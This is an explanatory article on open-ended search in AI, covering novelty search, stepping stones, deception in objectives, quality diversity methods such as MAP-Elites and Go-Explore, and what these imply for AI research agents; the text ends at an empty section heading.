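# Open-ended search and stepping stones as models of machine learning discovery

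## What is a stepping stone, and why does it matter for automated AI research?

Open-endedness research is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies search processes that keep producing new things instead of settling on one answer. It is closely tied to artificial life, which tries to reproduce the inventiveness of biological evolution in a computer. Its best-known claim is that a search that judges everything by closeness to an ambitious goal tends to throw away the intermediate finds that lead to it. Researchers in the field call these finds stepping stones. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, made the claim about programs that steer simulated robots, and they later extended it to science, art and invention. The claim now matters in practice because AI systems carry out part of the research that produces new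 AI systems, and many of them work by proposing a change, measuring a score and building on whatever scored well.

### Discovery as search

A search, in the technical sense used here, consists of a space of candidates, a way of making new candidates from old ones, and a rule for which candidates to keep. Almost any discovery can be described as the result of a search if the space is large enough. In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman treat painting a masterpiece as finding it among all possible images, nearly all of which look like television static.

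*Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression* (2025), a paper on programs that look for formulas to fit data, gives a formal version of this idea. It treats hypotheses as points in a space of functions, and an agent as an operator that turns existing hypotheses into new ones. Applying the operator repeatedly traces a path, which ideally ends in a region where formulas are both accurate and simple. The paper also requires that the agent's outputs be valid inputs, because otherwise one find could not lead to another.

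Most searches in machine learning use an objective, a fixed measure of closeness to a goal, to determine what to keep. Lehman and Stanley's robots had to get through a maze, and the objective was *b* − *d*, where *d* is the robot's distance from the exit when time ran out and *b* is a constant (300) that kept the score positive. In a maze without obstacles, this objective would be a perfect guide because every step towards the exit would raise the score.

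The searcher in that experiment was an evolutionary algorithm, a program modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly replaces the worse-scoring ones with copies of the better-scoring ones, each with small random changes. Lehman and Stanley used a population of 250 small neural networks, which are made of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths determine the output. Each network steered one robot. A new network inherited its connection strengths with small changes, and had a 10% chance of gaining a connection and a 0.5% chance of gaining a unit. A run could last 250,000 trials. The algorithm does not plan ahead, so any foresight in the search must come from the score.

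### A row of nine positions

A very small search is enough to show how a score can fail. Nine positions stand in a row, each with a score:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

A searcher starts at position 1, moves one place at a time, and accepts a move only if the score rises. Computer scientists call this hill climbing. The searcher stops at position 4, which scores 3, because both neighbours score 2. Position 4 is a local optimum because no single move from it raises the score. A higher score exists further away.

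To reach the 10, the searcher would have had to accept three losses in a row, to 2, then 1, then 0. That 0, at position 7, is no better than the score it started with, but the next two moves lead to the 5 and then the 10, the highest score in the row.

If the same searcher starts at position 6, the 10 is three places to its right, but the only immediate improvement is to the left, so it moves to the 3 and stays there. This is called deception, and it is worse than merely getting stuck because raising the objective leads the search away from the path to the goal. In a longer paper, *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley argue that methods for reducing the effects of deception don't address its cause, since the objective itself may be leading the search in the wrong direction.

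A stepping stone is a discovery that makes a later discovery reachable, whether or not the two are similar. Positions 2 through 8 are all stepping stones to the 10, although the score rewarded only positions 2, 3, 4 and 8. Five of the eight moves from one end of the row to the other raise the score. A score that is right most of the way can still make a search fail if it is wrong at a point the search has to pass.

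The row is also easy to solve with other kinds of search. A searcher that could jump four places would go from position 4 to the 5 at position 8, and from there to the 10, so whether the 3 is a trap depends on the moves available as much as on the scores. Another searcher could restart from a random position whenever it got stuck. If it always took the steeper of two upward moves, each attempt would have a one-in-three chance of success, because starts at positions 7, 8 and 9 all end at the 10. A searcher that ignored the scores and went only to places it had not yet been (roughly the idea of novelty search) would reach the 10 in eight moves, though in a row there is only ever one new place to go. None of these methods is sure to work in a large space. The region from which climbing succeeds may be too small for random starts to hit, and the jump needed to clear the valley may be too long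 to guess.

### What deception looks like in practice

Lehman and Stanley made their mazes deceptive by including dead ends that run close to the exit. A robot that stops in one of them scores well because the score depends on how close it ends up to the exit. In the harder of the two mazes, the search has to pass through behaviour that scores much lower before it finds a network that gets the robot out.

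Their paper also cites a case where the score gives no useful signal, rather than a misleading one. A simulated two-legged walker falls over at every attempt, so a score for walking doesn't reflect improvements in how its legs swing. Earlier researchers supplied the missing step by hand, first hanging the walker from a string. Lehman and Stanley object that designing such sequences of easier tasks takes close knowledge of the problem and careful supervision.

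Stanley and Lehman's favourite everyday example of a deceptive problem is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the victim pulls. The victim escapes by pushing inwards, so scoring moves by how close the fingers are to freedom ranks the right move last. The trap has a single deceptive step, and people solve it in a minute, but Stanley and Lehman expect ambitious goals to involve many such steps, most of them odd-looking. Vacuum tubes, for example, were essential to the first computers, but nobody developed them with computers in mind. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) argues that objectives often penalise the intermediate steps a search needs because those steps do not look like the goal.

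A deceptive objective makes a population of candidates crowd together. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2017) describes evolutionary algorithms with a single objective as converging on small areas of the search space and missing stepping stones available elsewhere. Even a large population that keeps producing new candidates can explore very little of the space.

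The claim applies only to distant goals. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* accepts that setting a goal as an objective and pursuing it makes good sense when the goal is only one stepping stone away. Lehman and Stanley's rule of thumb is that the more ambitious the goal, the more likely it is to be deceptive. This is reasonable, but it gives no way to judge in advance how distant a goal is. They compare discovery to crossing a lake in thick mist, where a walker sees only the nearest stones and cannot tell how many remain. Any goal that somebody reaches by aiming at it can therefore be called modest afterwards, which makes the claim hard to refute.

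### From simulated robots to researchers

People apply this picture both to algorithms searching a simulated world, such as the maze, and to researchers searching for better machine learning methods. In the second case, the candidates are network designs, training procedures and datasets. New ones come from altering or combining old ones, and benchmark scores, reviewers and budgets determine which survive.

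Applying the maze results to the research community is an inference that needs testing. An experimenter can run the same maze search forty times under each of two rules, but nobody can rerun the history of machine learning. Researchers also differ from the searcher in the row in ways that ought to help them. They can recognise a loss as temporary and accept it on purpose, and they can reason their way across several positions at once. They also don't all pursue the same score, so a method that one group drops may survive in another group that wants something else from it. Stanley and Lehman acknowledge that a system of people with differing objectives has no single objective overall. The maze experiments show that pursuing an objective can make a search fail, but not how often research problems are like this or how often researchers are naive enough for it to matter.

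The comparison with search is much closer to literal for AI research agents, which are systems that propose research ideas and in many cases run the experiments. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (2026) identifies the same core loop in program-search systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve and in the agents known as "AI scientists". In this loop, a large language model modifies an artefact, usually code, to improve a score from an automatic checker. The paper proposes running a collection of hill-climbing chains that can restart, and using a formula to choose which chains get more of the budget. This method is a refined version of starting afresh in the row of nine.

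Researchers also study these agents as search procedures. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six of them on 18 machine learning tasks. Each agent ran three times per task, with 100 optimisation steps per run, for a total of 324 runs. Every agent used the same language model, GPT-5.4, so that differences in performance would come from the search strategy rather than the model's ability.

The moves in the row are only loosely comparable to those of a research agent. A move in the row goes one place left or right, but a research agent's moves come from a language model trained on a lot of human research. The model might propose a change that crosses a valley in one jump, or it might keep proposing the same few familiar changes. The loop allows either, so its structure alone doesn't determine which will happen.

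### New ground or the same few ideas

AI agents already do a growing share of machine learning research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's November estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

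So far, people choose the direction of research. OpenAI reports that its staff still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write. An automated researcher, as meant here, would also make those choices. It would decide which results to build on, and could either keep making new discoveries, each leading to another, or keep reworking the same few ideas.

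If automated research keeps producing stepping stones, speeding it up will speed up progress for as long as there is enough computing power and data. But if it stays within a narrow set of ideas, speeding it up will exhaust those ideas sooner, and progress will slow until people or some other process supplies new ones.

This matters now because AI research is already speeding up. METR, which evaluates AI capabilities, had inside access to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Lorica (2026) summarises it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic is improving its models roughly twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on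 how one analyses the benchmarks, with twofold as a central figure. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

The extrapolation assumes that the supply of ideas keeps up, and there is little evidence on whether it will. Much of what METR measured involved tasks with clear answers, where a score is a reliable guide. An earlier METR note, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), found in August that the public record of algorithmic optimisation did not yet show appreciable acceleration. The note presents this as somewhat puzzling, since language models had by then improved on the best known results for several optimisation problems at trivial cost.

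Agents have done worse on work without a clear score. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars to spend. The agents dropped their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed course, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is limited evidence, because there were only two cases and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the work. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who led the study, expect hill climbing on checkable tasks to speed up progress in narrow areas such as efficiency, but doubt that it will bring explosive progress in AI overall.

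## How does searching for novelty work, and when does it beat aiming at the goal?

Novelty search decides which candidates to keep by scoring how different they are, instead of how well they meet the objective. The rest of the evolutionary algorithm stays the same. Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search and objective-based search with identical settings, so any difference in the results came from what the score measured.

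Lehman and Stanley argue that searching for novelty can reach a goal without aiming at it because simple behaviours run out. The first simulated walkers all fall over, and a new way of falling earns a high score only while it is new. After a few of these, a walker can do something different only by staying upright for longer, and eventually by walking. Their networks came from NEAT, a method that starts with very small networks and adds units and connections over time, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones.

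### How the score works

The experimenter first decides how to describe what a candidate does. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the robot's coordinates when time ran out and ignored its route. The set of all possible descriptions is the behaviour space. Many different networks leave the robot in the same corner, and novelty search treats them all as one behaviour, so it takes far less computation than trying every possible network.

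Each candidate then gets a novelty score, which is its average distance in behaviour space from its *k* nearest neighbours:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the second nearest, and so on. The neighbours come from the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. Lehman and Stanley set *k* to 15, but an example with *k* = 2 is easier to follow. Suppose four robots stop in a long corridor, 1, 2, 4 and 10 metres from the start, and the archive is empty.

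| Stopping point | Distances to the other three | Two nearest | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1, 3, 9 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 m | 1, 2, 8 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 m | 2, 3, 6 | 2 and 3 | 2.5 |
| 10 m | 6, 8, 9 | 6 and 8 | 7 |

The robot at 10 metres scores highest, so it is the most likely to produce offspring. If the exit were just behind the wall at 4 metres, and the only route to it went round the far end of the corridor, an objective based on straight-line distance would have favoured the robot at 4 metres.

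Now a fifth robot stops at 11 metres. Its nearest neighbours are 1 and 7 metres away, so it scores 4. The robot at 10 metres hasn't changed its behaviour, but that behaviour is no longer rare. Its nearest neighbours are now 1 and 6 metres away, so its score drops from 7 to 3.5.

The archive stops the search from returning to behaviours it has already found. A population has a fixed size, so old candidates disappear, and without a record their behaviours would soon count as new again. In the 2008 experiments, as Lehman and Stanley describe them, a candidate entered the archive if its novelty score was above a threshold, which started at 3. In the corridor of four robots, only the one at 10 metres would have qualified. If 2,500 trials passed without a new entry, the threshold fell by 5%, and if more than four candidates entered in that time, it rose by 20%. Any candidate also had a 0.1% chance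 of entering regardless of its score.

Novelty search uses the goal only to decide when to stop. After each trial, the program checks whether the robot finished close enough to the exit, and ends the search if it did. The method therefore still needs a person or a test to identify a solution.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, disagree with critics who call novelty just another objective. They argue that an objective describes a region of the space where the search should go, while novelty favours no region and changes with every new find. The corridor example supports this, since the same robot's novelty score fell from 7 to 3.5. Somebody still has to design the novelty score, though, and many of the method's failures come from that design.

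### The mazes and the walking robot

The maze robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest wall and four that gave the direction of the exit. It had 400 time steps, and finishing within five units of the exit counted as a solution. Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with search that aimed at the objective, and with a control that gave every network a random score. They ran each method 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 trials in each run.

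| Maze | Novelty search | Objective | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved, after 18,274 trials on average | 40 of 40, after 56,334 trials | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40, after 35,109 trials on average when successful | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, the objective was a useful guide, though slower than novelty. Searches that used it succeeded every time, while the random control succeeded only about half the time. In the hard maze, the objective did no better than the random control. Its runs clustered around the dead ends, while the end points from novelty search spread over the whole maze.

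Novelty search also found simpler solutions. Its successful networks for the medium maze had about 25 connections on average, compared with 67 for those found by searching for the objective. Lehman and Stanley suggested in 2008 that this was because deceptive scores often keep a search that follows the objective from finding compact solutions.

The experimenters had built both mazes to be deceptive, so neither was a fair sample of problems. They later generated 360 mazes at random, with shortest routes between 10 and 100 squares long. They also replaced the neural networks with small evolved programs, which used instructions such as "turn left" and "check for a wall ahead". They ran each method ten times on each maze. Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than objective-based search or random selection did, and it benefited more from extra generations.

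However, all three methods got worse as the routes got longer, and none reliably solved more than a few mazes with routes above 80 squares. Lehman and Stanley take this as tentative evidence that some specific, ambitious goals can't be reached from a random start, whatever the search rewards. The result is therefore evidence against searching by objective, but it doesn't show that novelty search is a dependable way to reach a chosen distant goal.

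The walking experiment was a harder test, because a walker has to keep its balance and repeat a rhythm. The two-legged robot had six joint movements. Its network received only two inputs, which indicated whether each foot was touching the ground. Each trial lasted 15 simulated seconds. The objective was the distance covered, and the behaviour description was the position of the robot's centre of mass at every second.

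Across 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for those from objective-based search. The single best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, against 6.8 metres for the best from objective-based search. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the objective runs settled on walkers that took fewer than four steps. Lunging forward and falling scores well on distance, so a search that rewards distance tends to get stuck on it. Novelty search's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres, so many of its walkers were poor too.

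*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable (2020)* helps explain these results. In three simulated environments, it measured how much of the reachable behaviour space a population could cover through its offspring. Under novelty search, this coverage quickly rose to its maximum, even when no single candidate's offspring could cover the whole space. Populations selected by an objective, or at random, tended to explore only part of it. A population that can produce offspring almost anywhere in the space is less likely to miss a stepping stone because of where it settled.

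### The maze with an open wall

Novelty search usually failed when Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could drive out into empty space. It succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for search aimed at the objective, and the difference was not statistically significant.

In the closed maze, a robot that keeps hitting the same walls soon stops getting any reward for novelty. To finish somewhere new, it has to get round them, so searching for novelty also teaches it to steer. Outside the maze, a robot can keep finishing somewhere new by leaving at slightly different angles, without learning anything about corridors. The walls partly replace an objective because they rule out most of the easy ways to finish somewhere new.

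A research agent rewarded for producing different code would face the same problem. It could rewrite a training program in endless ways, and we would learn nothing from most of them. Requiring each version to run and train a model would limit the search, though probably not by much.

Lehman and Stanley's own remedy was to add a minimum standard. According to the summary in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011), a candidate below the standard gets a novelty score of zero. This shrinks the space again, but the experimenter has to know enough about the task to set the standard.

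Other researchers found similar problems in large search spaces. Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, used a task with a much larger solution space than those in earlier studies and found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for the objective. Gomes (2013), working on groups of simple robots, warns that much of a novelty search can take place in regions that are new but unfruitful.

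### Choosing which differences count

The size of the behaviour space only partly determines how hard the search is. Lehman and Stanley described each trial with 400 numbers by recording the maze robot's position 200 times, and novelty search still solved the hard maze without a significant loss of speed. They also tested coarser descriptions by laying grids over the maze and treating robots that finished in the same square as identical. Even the worst grid, which allowed just 16 distinct behaviours, made the search only about three times slower.

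A different simplification hurt novelty search, which solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs when robots were described by their distance from the exit, the same quantity that the objective used. Under this description, two robots equally far from the exit look identical, even if one is in a dead end and the other is on the right path. Once the search has found the dead end, it gives the robot on the right path no reward for novelty.

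To work out what a good description has to do, Kistemaker and Whiteson compared candidates by their descendants' prospects, meaning the chance that the offspring reach a given value of the objective after some number of rounds of mutation. If two candidates have the same prospects, the description should treat them as one, because exploring both is a waste. If their prospects differ a lot, merging them may make the search miss the more promising one.

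They tested this on a 100 by 100 grid, where the search started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one. Each candidate had four points on the grid, but only the first counted towards the goal. When the description included all four points, 29 of 70 runs failed within two million trials. When it included only the first, the search took 63,440 trials on average.

The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, so a square on one side has the same prospects as its mirror image. Treating such pairs as identical cut the average to 27,427 trials. Folding the grid along the other diagonal produced a space of the same size, but only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. That fold makes the goal corner identical to the starting corner, so a candidate that reached the goal would not have counted as novel.

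These experiments also suggest another explanation for the 400-number result, which Lehman and Stanley had attributed to NEAT trying small networks first. Kistemaker and Whiteson found that in the hard maze a robot's earlier positions largely predict its final one, so the extra numbers add little information. In the medium maze, earlier positions predicted the final one less well, and a description with eight positions did worse than one with only the last. In a star-shaped maze, however, the longer description worked better. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspected that the maze's many narrow corridors were the cause but did not confirm it.

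They conclude that finding a good description of behaviour may be as hard as solving the original problem. The designer needs to know which features of behaviour affect success, but not how they affect it, so this takes less knowledge than designing a reliable objective. *Agent Spaces (2021)* raises the same difficulty, noting that exploration, diversity and the final reward all depend on the practitioner's beliefs. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space (2021)* also treats having to tailor the space by hand as a limitation, and instead uses one that the program learns.

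### When the objective is good enough

Novelty search helps little when improving on the objective leads toward the goal. In an empty room, a search that follows the objective needs about *n* successful steps to reach an exit *n* steps away. A search that spreads evenly across the floor has to cover an area that grows with *n*². If the exit is ten times as far away, the first search needs ten times as many steps and the second needs about a hundred times as many. If the description had three independent features instead of two, the second would need about a thousand times as many.

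Spreading out is therefore worthwhile only when following the objective fails or wastes a lot of effort. Even partial deception can waste that much, since in the medium maze the search that followed the objective always reached the goal but took three times as long as novelty search.

Novelty search is also bad at refining the solutions it finds. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters (2021)* points out that it cannot exploit the rewards it comes across. A program that compares end points does not distinguish a robot that reaches the exit clumsily from one that reaches it quickly. Lehman and Stanley accept this and suggest using novelty to find an approximate solution and an objective to refine it. They cite Jean-Baptiste Mouret's replication of the maze experiment, in which novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with the objective found more exact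 ones.

### Competing only with neighbours

Quality diversity takes this combination further and changes the goal of the search. *Quality Diversity (2016)* describes the goal as a collection of candidates that is as varied as possible, in which each member is as good as possible for its kind. The search uses the objective only to compare candidates that behave alike.

The first such method was novelty search with local competition, which gives each candidate two scores, the usual novelty score and the share of its nearest neighbours in behaviour space that it beats on the objective. Suppose the behaviour description is a simulated creature's height and weight, the objective is speed, and each creature is compared with its 20 nearest neighbours. A tall creature that moves at 2 metres per minute and beats 15 of its neighbours gets a local score of 0.75. A small one that moves at 6 metres per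 minute but beats only 5 of its neighbours gets 0.25, although it is three times as fast.

The program ranks one candidate above another when the first is at least as good on both scores and better on one. It does not add the scores. A candidate can therefore survive because it is unusual or because it is the best of a familiar kind. In the method's first demonstration, a single run produced virtual creatures with different bodies and ways of walking.

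*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in detail MAP-Elites, a much simpler algorithm that does something similar. The experimenter chooses a few features and divides each into ranges, which produces a grid. The grid is both the archive and the population, and each cell holds the best candidate found so far with that combination of features.

Here is a small grid for simulated robots. The features are height and weight, and each number is the speed of the fastest robot found for that cell.

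| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short** | 4 | 3 | empty |
| **Medium height** | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| **Tall** | empty | 5 | empty |

In one update, the program picks a filled cell at random, say the one with the short, light robot with speed 4. It copies that robot's design, makes a random change, and tests the result. The new robot is of medium height and weight, with speed 3. The program compares it only with the robot already in the cell for that height and weight, which has speed 2, so the new robot replaces it. The parent stays in its own cell. If the new robot had reached only speed 1, the program would have discarded it.

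If the change had instead produced a tall, heavy robot with speed 0.5, the program would have kept it because that cell was empty. Seven cells would then be filled, and although this robot would be the slowest in the grid, it would have the same one-in-seven chance of becoming the next parent as the robot with speed 6.

The first of these updates is an example of goal switching. The program altered a short robot and produced the best medium-height design so far, although it was not trying to improve medium-height robots. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches that each aimed at one cell. This result supports the idea of stepping stones quite directly, because the separate searches had the same targets and differed only in that they could not borrow from each other. Mouret and Clune describe the data in their own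 paper as preliminary.

The row of nine positions from the previous section shows how MAP-Elites gets past a trap. Each position is its own cell. A hill climber stops at position 4, but MAP-Elites also keeps positions 5, 6 and 7 once it has reached them, because nothing else competes for those cells. If each update picks a filled position at random and steps left or right with equal chance, the search reaches the 10 at the end after 72 updates on average. A searcher that always goes somewhere new needs only eight moves. MAP-Elites is slower because most of its updates start from positions whose neighbours are already filled. *Quality Diversity* tests a variant that picks parents in proportion to their novelty, but in the paper's hardest mazes this was not significantly better at reaching the exit.

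Later systems that keep archives of this kind include AlphaEvolve, some agents that modify their own code, and POET, which also invents new problems.

### Quality diversity can fail too

*Quality Diversity* tested fifteen versions of these methods in 900 runs on three mazes. Some searches classified a robot's behaviour by where it finished, and others by which of four compass directions it mostly faced during each fifth of the trial. The second method gives 1,024 possible behaviours, all of which robots can produce without reaching the exit.

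In the two harder mazes, every search that used only compass directions made significantly less progress than a plain search for the objective. On the hardest maze, the only one of these searches to find any solutions was a version of MAP-Elites that can store a second, weaker candidate in each cell, and it found two in 20 runs. All the searches that used end points, with or without directions, did significantly better than the plain search for the objective.

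Even in the easiest maze, three of the 20 MAP-Elites runs that used directions filled the whole grid, but many cells held poor robots, mostly ones that drove around inside the main trap. Each archive was as varied as its own measure allowed, yet the search was stuck in many cells. A count of distinct ideas from research agents could mislead in the same way if it is based on differences that have little to do with what makes research succeed.

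The best remedy in these tests was to use both descriptions at once, one to keep the search moving through the maze and the other to collect the variety the experimenters wanted. One such combination was among the best in all three mazes on a measure that counts both the variety and quality of behaviours. *Quality Diversity* also recommends trying a plain objective first, since a problem that a plain objective solves consistently may not need the added complexity.

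### Going back before exploring

Storing a promising find helps only if the search can get back to it, which may take hundreds of exact moves in a video game. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) built an algorithm to address this difficulty and tested it on two Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. Rewards in both are rare, and in Pitfall many moves also lose points, so earlier programs learned to stand still or pace near the start.

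The usual remedy at the time was to give the program a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Ecoffet and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this. The first, which they call detachment, arises because a novelty bonus runs out, like the robot's score at 10 metres. Suppose a program explores half of a western maze, wanders by chance into an eastern one, and explores all of that. It no longer earns a bonus for following the path back to the unfinished western half, and it has probably forgotten the way.

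The second weakness is derailment. Learning programs explore by randomly varying what they already do, which also disturbs the moves that lead back to a promising place. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong and any mistake is fatal, a path of 100 moves succeeds about 37% of the time, and a path of 500 moves less than 1% of the time.

Go-Explore avoids both by separating the return from the exploration. It shrinks each frame of the game to a coarse grey image, 11 squares by 8, and treats frames that then look the same as one cell. It stores each new cell together with a way of reaching it. The program then repeats four steps:

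1. It picks a stored cell, usually with a preference for promising ones, such as cells it has rarely visited.
2. It returns to that cell without adding any random moves.
3. It explores from there with random moves.
4. It stores any new cells, and any better routes to cells it already has.

A second phase trains a neural network to imitate the best routes. The network can then play the ordinary game, where small random disturbances would make a memorised list of moves fail.

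In 2019, Go-Explore scored far higher than earlier programs. On Montezuma's Revenge, standard learning programs had scored 2,500 or less, and the best programs with novelty bonuses averaged around 11,500. Go-Explore averaged 43,763 without specific knowledge of the game. When its cells also recorded the character's position, the room, the level and the keys, it averaged 666,474, and its best run passed 18 million, about ten times the human record. With similar information, it averaged 59,494 on Pitfall. No earlier program had scored above zero on that game without a human demonstration or a fully predictable version of the game for testing. A later paper on the method used the rule as its title, *First return, then explore (2020)*.

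The easiest way for Go-Explore to return to a cell is to reset the game to a saved state. A player or a physical robot cannot do this, and researchers disagreed about whether it was fair. The objection is weaker for software research, because an agent can usually restore an earlier version of its code exactly, as long as it has kept that version and has some reason to go back to it.

### What objectives get back

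Quality diversity is based on the idea that difference alone is a poor reason to keep something. Without the objective, each cell in a MAP-Elites grid would keep whatever arrived first, and nothing would improve after that. Go-Explore relies on the objective even more, since its purpose is a high score in the game and its second phase learns from the routes that scored best. On this view, objectives are useful for improving a find and for choosing between finds of the same kind.

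Like novelty search, MAP-Elites and Go-Explore do not rank all candidates on one scale. A slow, heavy robot does not have to beat a fast, light one to stay in the archive, so it remains available if a later change makes it useful. This protection takes computing time, because the search keeps returning to candidates that may never lead to anything useful. It also covers only the kinds of difference that the archive records. In MAP-Elites, a person chooses the features of the grid, and even for Go-Explore's simple grey image, the designers found the size and number of shades by trying different settings.

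## Does the case against objectives hold outside simulations?

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman's argument about invention, science, business and art has four steps:

1. An ambitious result depends on intermediate finds that nobody has made yet.
2. Those finds rarely resemble the result.
3. Measuring progress by closeness to the result therefore steers people away from the finds they need.
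4. People who collect whatever seems interesting, with no destination in mind, will therefore get further.

The mathematician Reuben Hersh (2015), in *Novelty Wins, "Straight Toward Objective" Loses!*, welcomed the book as evidence for letting scientists follow their interests, and hoped it would change how funders behave. But the two experiments he describes in detail, the maze and the simulated walker, are very different from research funding. The wider case against objectives rests on historical examples and a website called Picbreeder.

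### Inventions and their parts

The vacuum tubes in the first computers came from unrelated work, and so did the magnetron, the key part of the microwave oven. Magnetrons are tubes that powered radar equipment, and in 1946 Percy Spencer noticed that one had melted the chocolate bar in his pocket. Stanley and Lehman hypothesize from such cases that almost nothing a major invention depends on came from people who had that invention in mind.

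The examples support a narrower claim, that people can't always work out from a goal which parts they will need, but the goal is a good guide to combining those parts once they exist. Nobody could have worked out from the idea of computation alone that they should study currents in a vacuum. But Konrad Zuse set out to build an automatic calculating machine, and by 1941 he had a working one made of telephone relays. Relays were also first developed for another purpose, which fits the hypothesis, but his machine shows that vacuum tubes weren't necessary. The Wright brothers needed an engine, which other people had invented for other purposes, but they built their gliders and wind tunnel in order to fly.

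The book's argument also suffers from survivorship bias, because it starts from successes and traces them backwards. Before Nintendo made video games, it tried running a taxi service, short-stay hotels and an instant rice business, and nearly went bankrupt. Stanley and Lehman present this as a winding path to success, but they leave out companies that wandered in the same way and did go bankrupt. To compare wandering with planning, we would need to know how often each one fails, and we can't learn that from a list of famous inventions.

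### Apollo and other planned successes

The Apollo programme seems to be a counterexample, since President Kennedy set the goal in 1961 and astronauts walked on the moon in 1969. But the book makes an exception for goals one stepping stone away, which suggests that the moon landing was already close enough to qualify. Rockets had put a person into orbit before Kennedy's speech, and the same speech a century earlier would have achieved nothing. A 2015 review on a University of York website illustrates the general point by saying that you will never reach the moon by climbing trees, however many you climb.

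This reply is only partly convincing. Apollo's engineers still had to develop a lunar lander, a way of docking in lunar orbit and a guidance computer specifically for the moon landing. If all this counts as one step, a step can be very large. Some of the earlier stepping stones were deliberate too, since rocket pioneers such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard had space travel in mind decades before anyone could attempt it.

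Apollo's planners understood the physics of rockets and orbits well enough to work backwards from the goal and list what was missing, which someone trying to build a computer in 1800 could not have done. They could derive the need for a docking mechanism even though it looks nothing like a footprint on the moon. The argument against objectives therefore applies where people can't work out the missing pieces from what they already know, and a lack of resemblance to the goal is not enough. That situation is probably common at the edge of research, but not every ambitious goal involves it.

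### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder gives a more complete record than the history of inventions, because it stored the ancestry of the images its users published. From 2008 until about 2016, visitors used it to breed pictures roughly as people breed dogs. Stanley's 2014 slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, report over 1,000 users.

Each picture came from a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network. The network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and returns the pixel's brightness. Running it for every pixel draws the picture. The network's units compute simple functions such as waves and bell curves. A bell curve is symmetrical, so a single bell-curve unit can make the whole picture symmetrical.

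A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. NEAT, the algorithm behind the early maze experiments, then made 15 new pictures by randomly changing the parents' networks. After some rounds, the visitor could publish a picture for anyone else to start from. The first networks had one hidden unit and five connections. Nearly all possible pictures are meaningless blobs, but users still found butterflies, cars, apples, dolphins and faces.

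Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, trace the 74 generations of pictures that led to a skull. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose them were not trying to make a skull. Visitors who wanted a particular picture, such as a flower or a butterfly, tended to fail and get frustrated, while novices without a target often found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations. Hersh reports that Stanley and Lehman came to their theory by noticing this pattern, so the theory was also an unplanned discovery.

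How closely the stepping stones resemble the result depends on who or what compares them. The skull's ancestors also include a face, which looks much like a skull to a person but much less so to a program that compares pixels. Other lines are stranger, such as one in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) that runs from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car.

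### Breeding the same pictures on purpose

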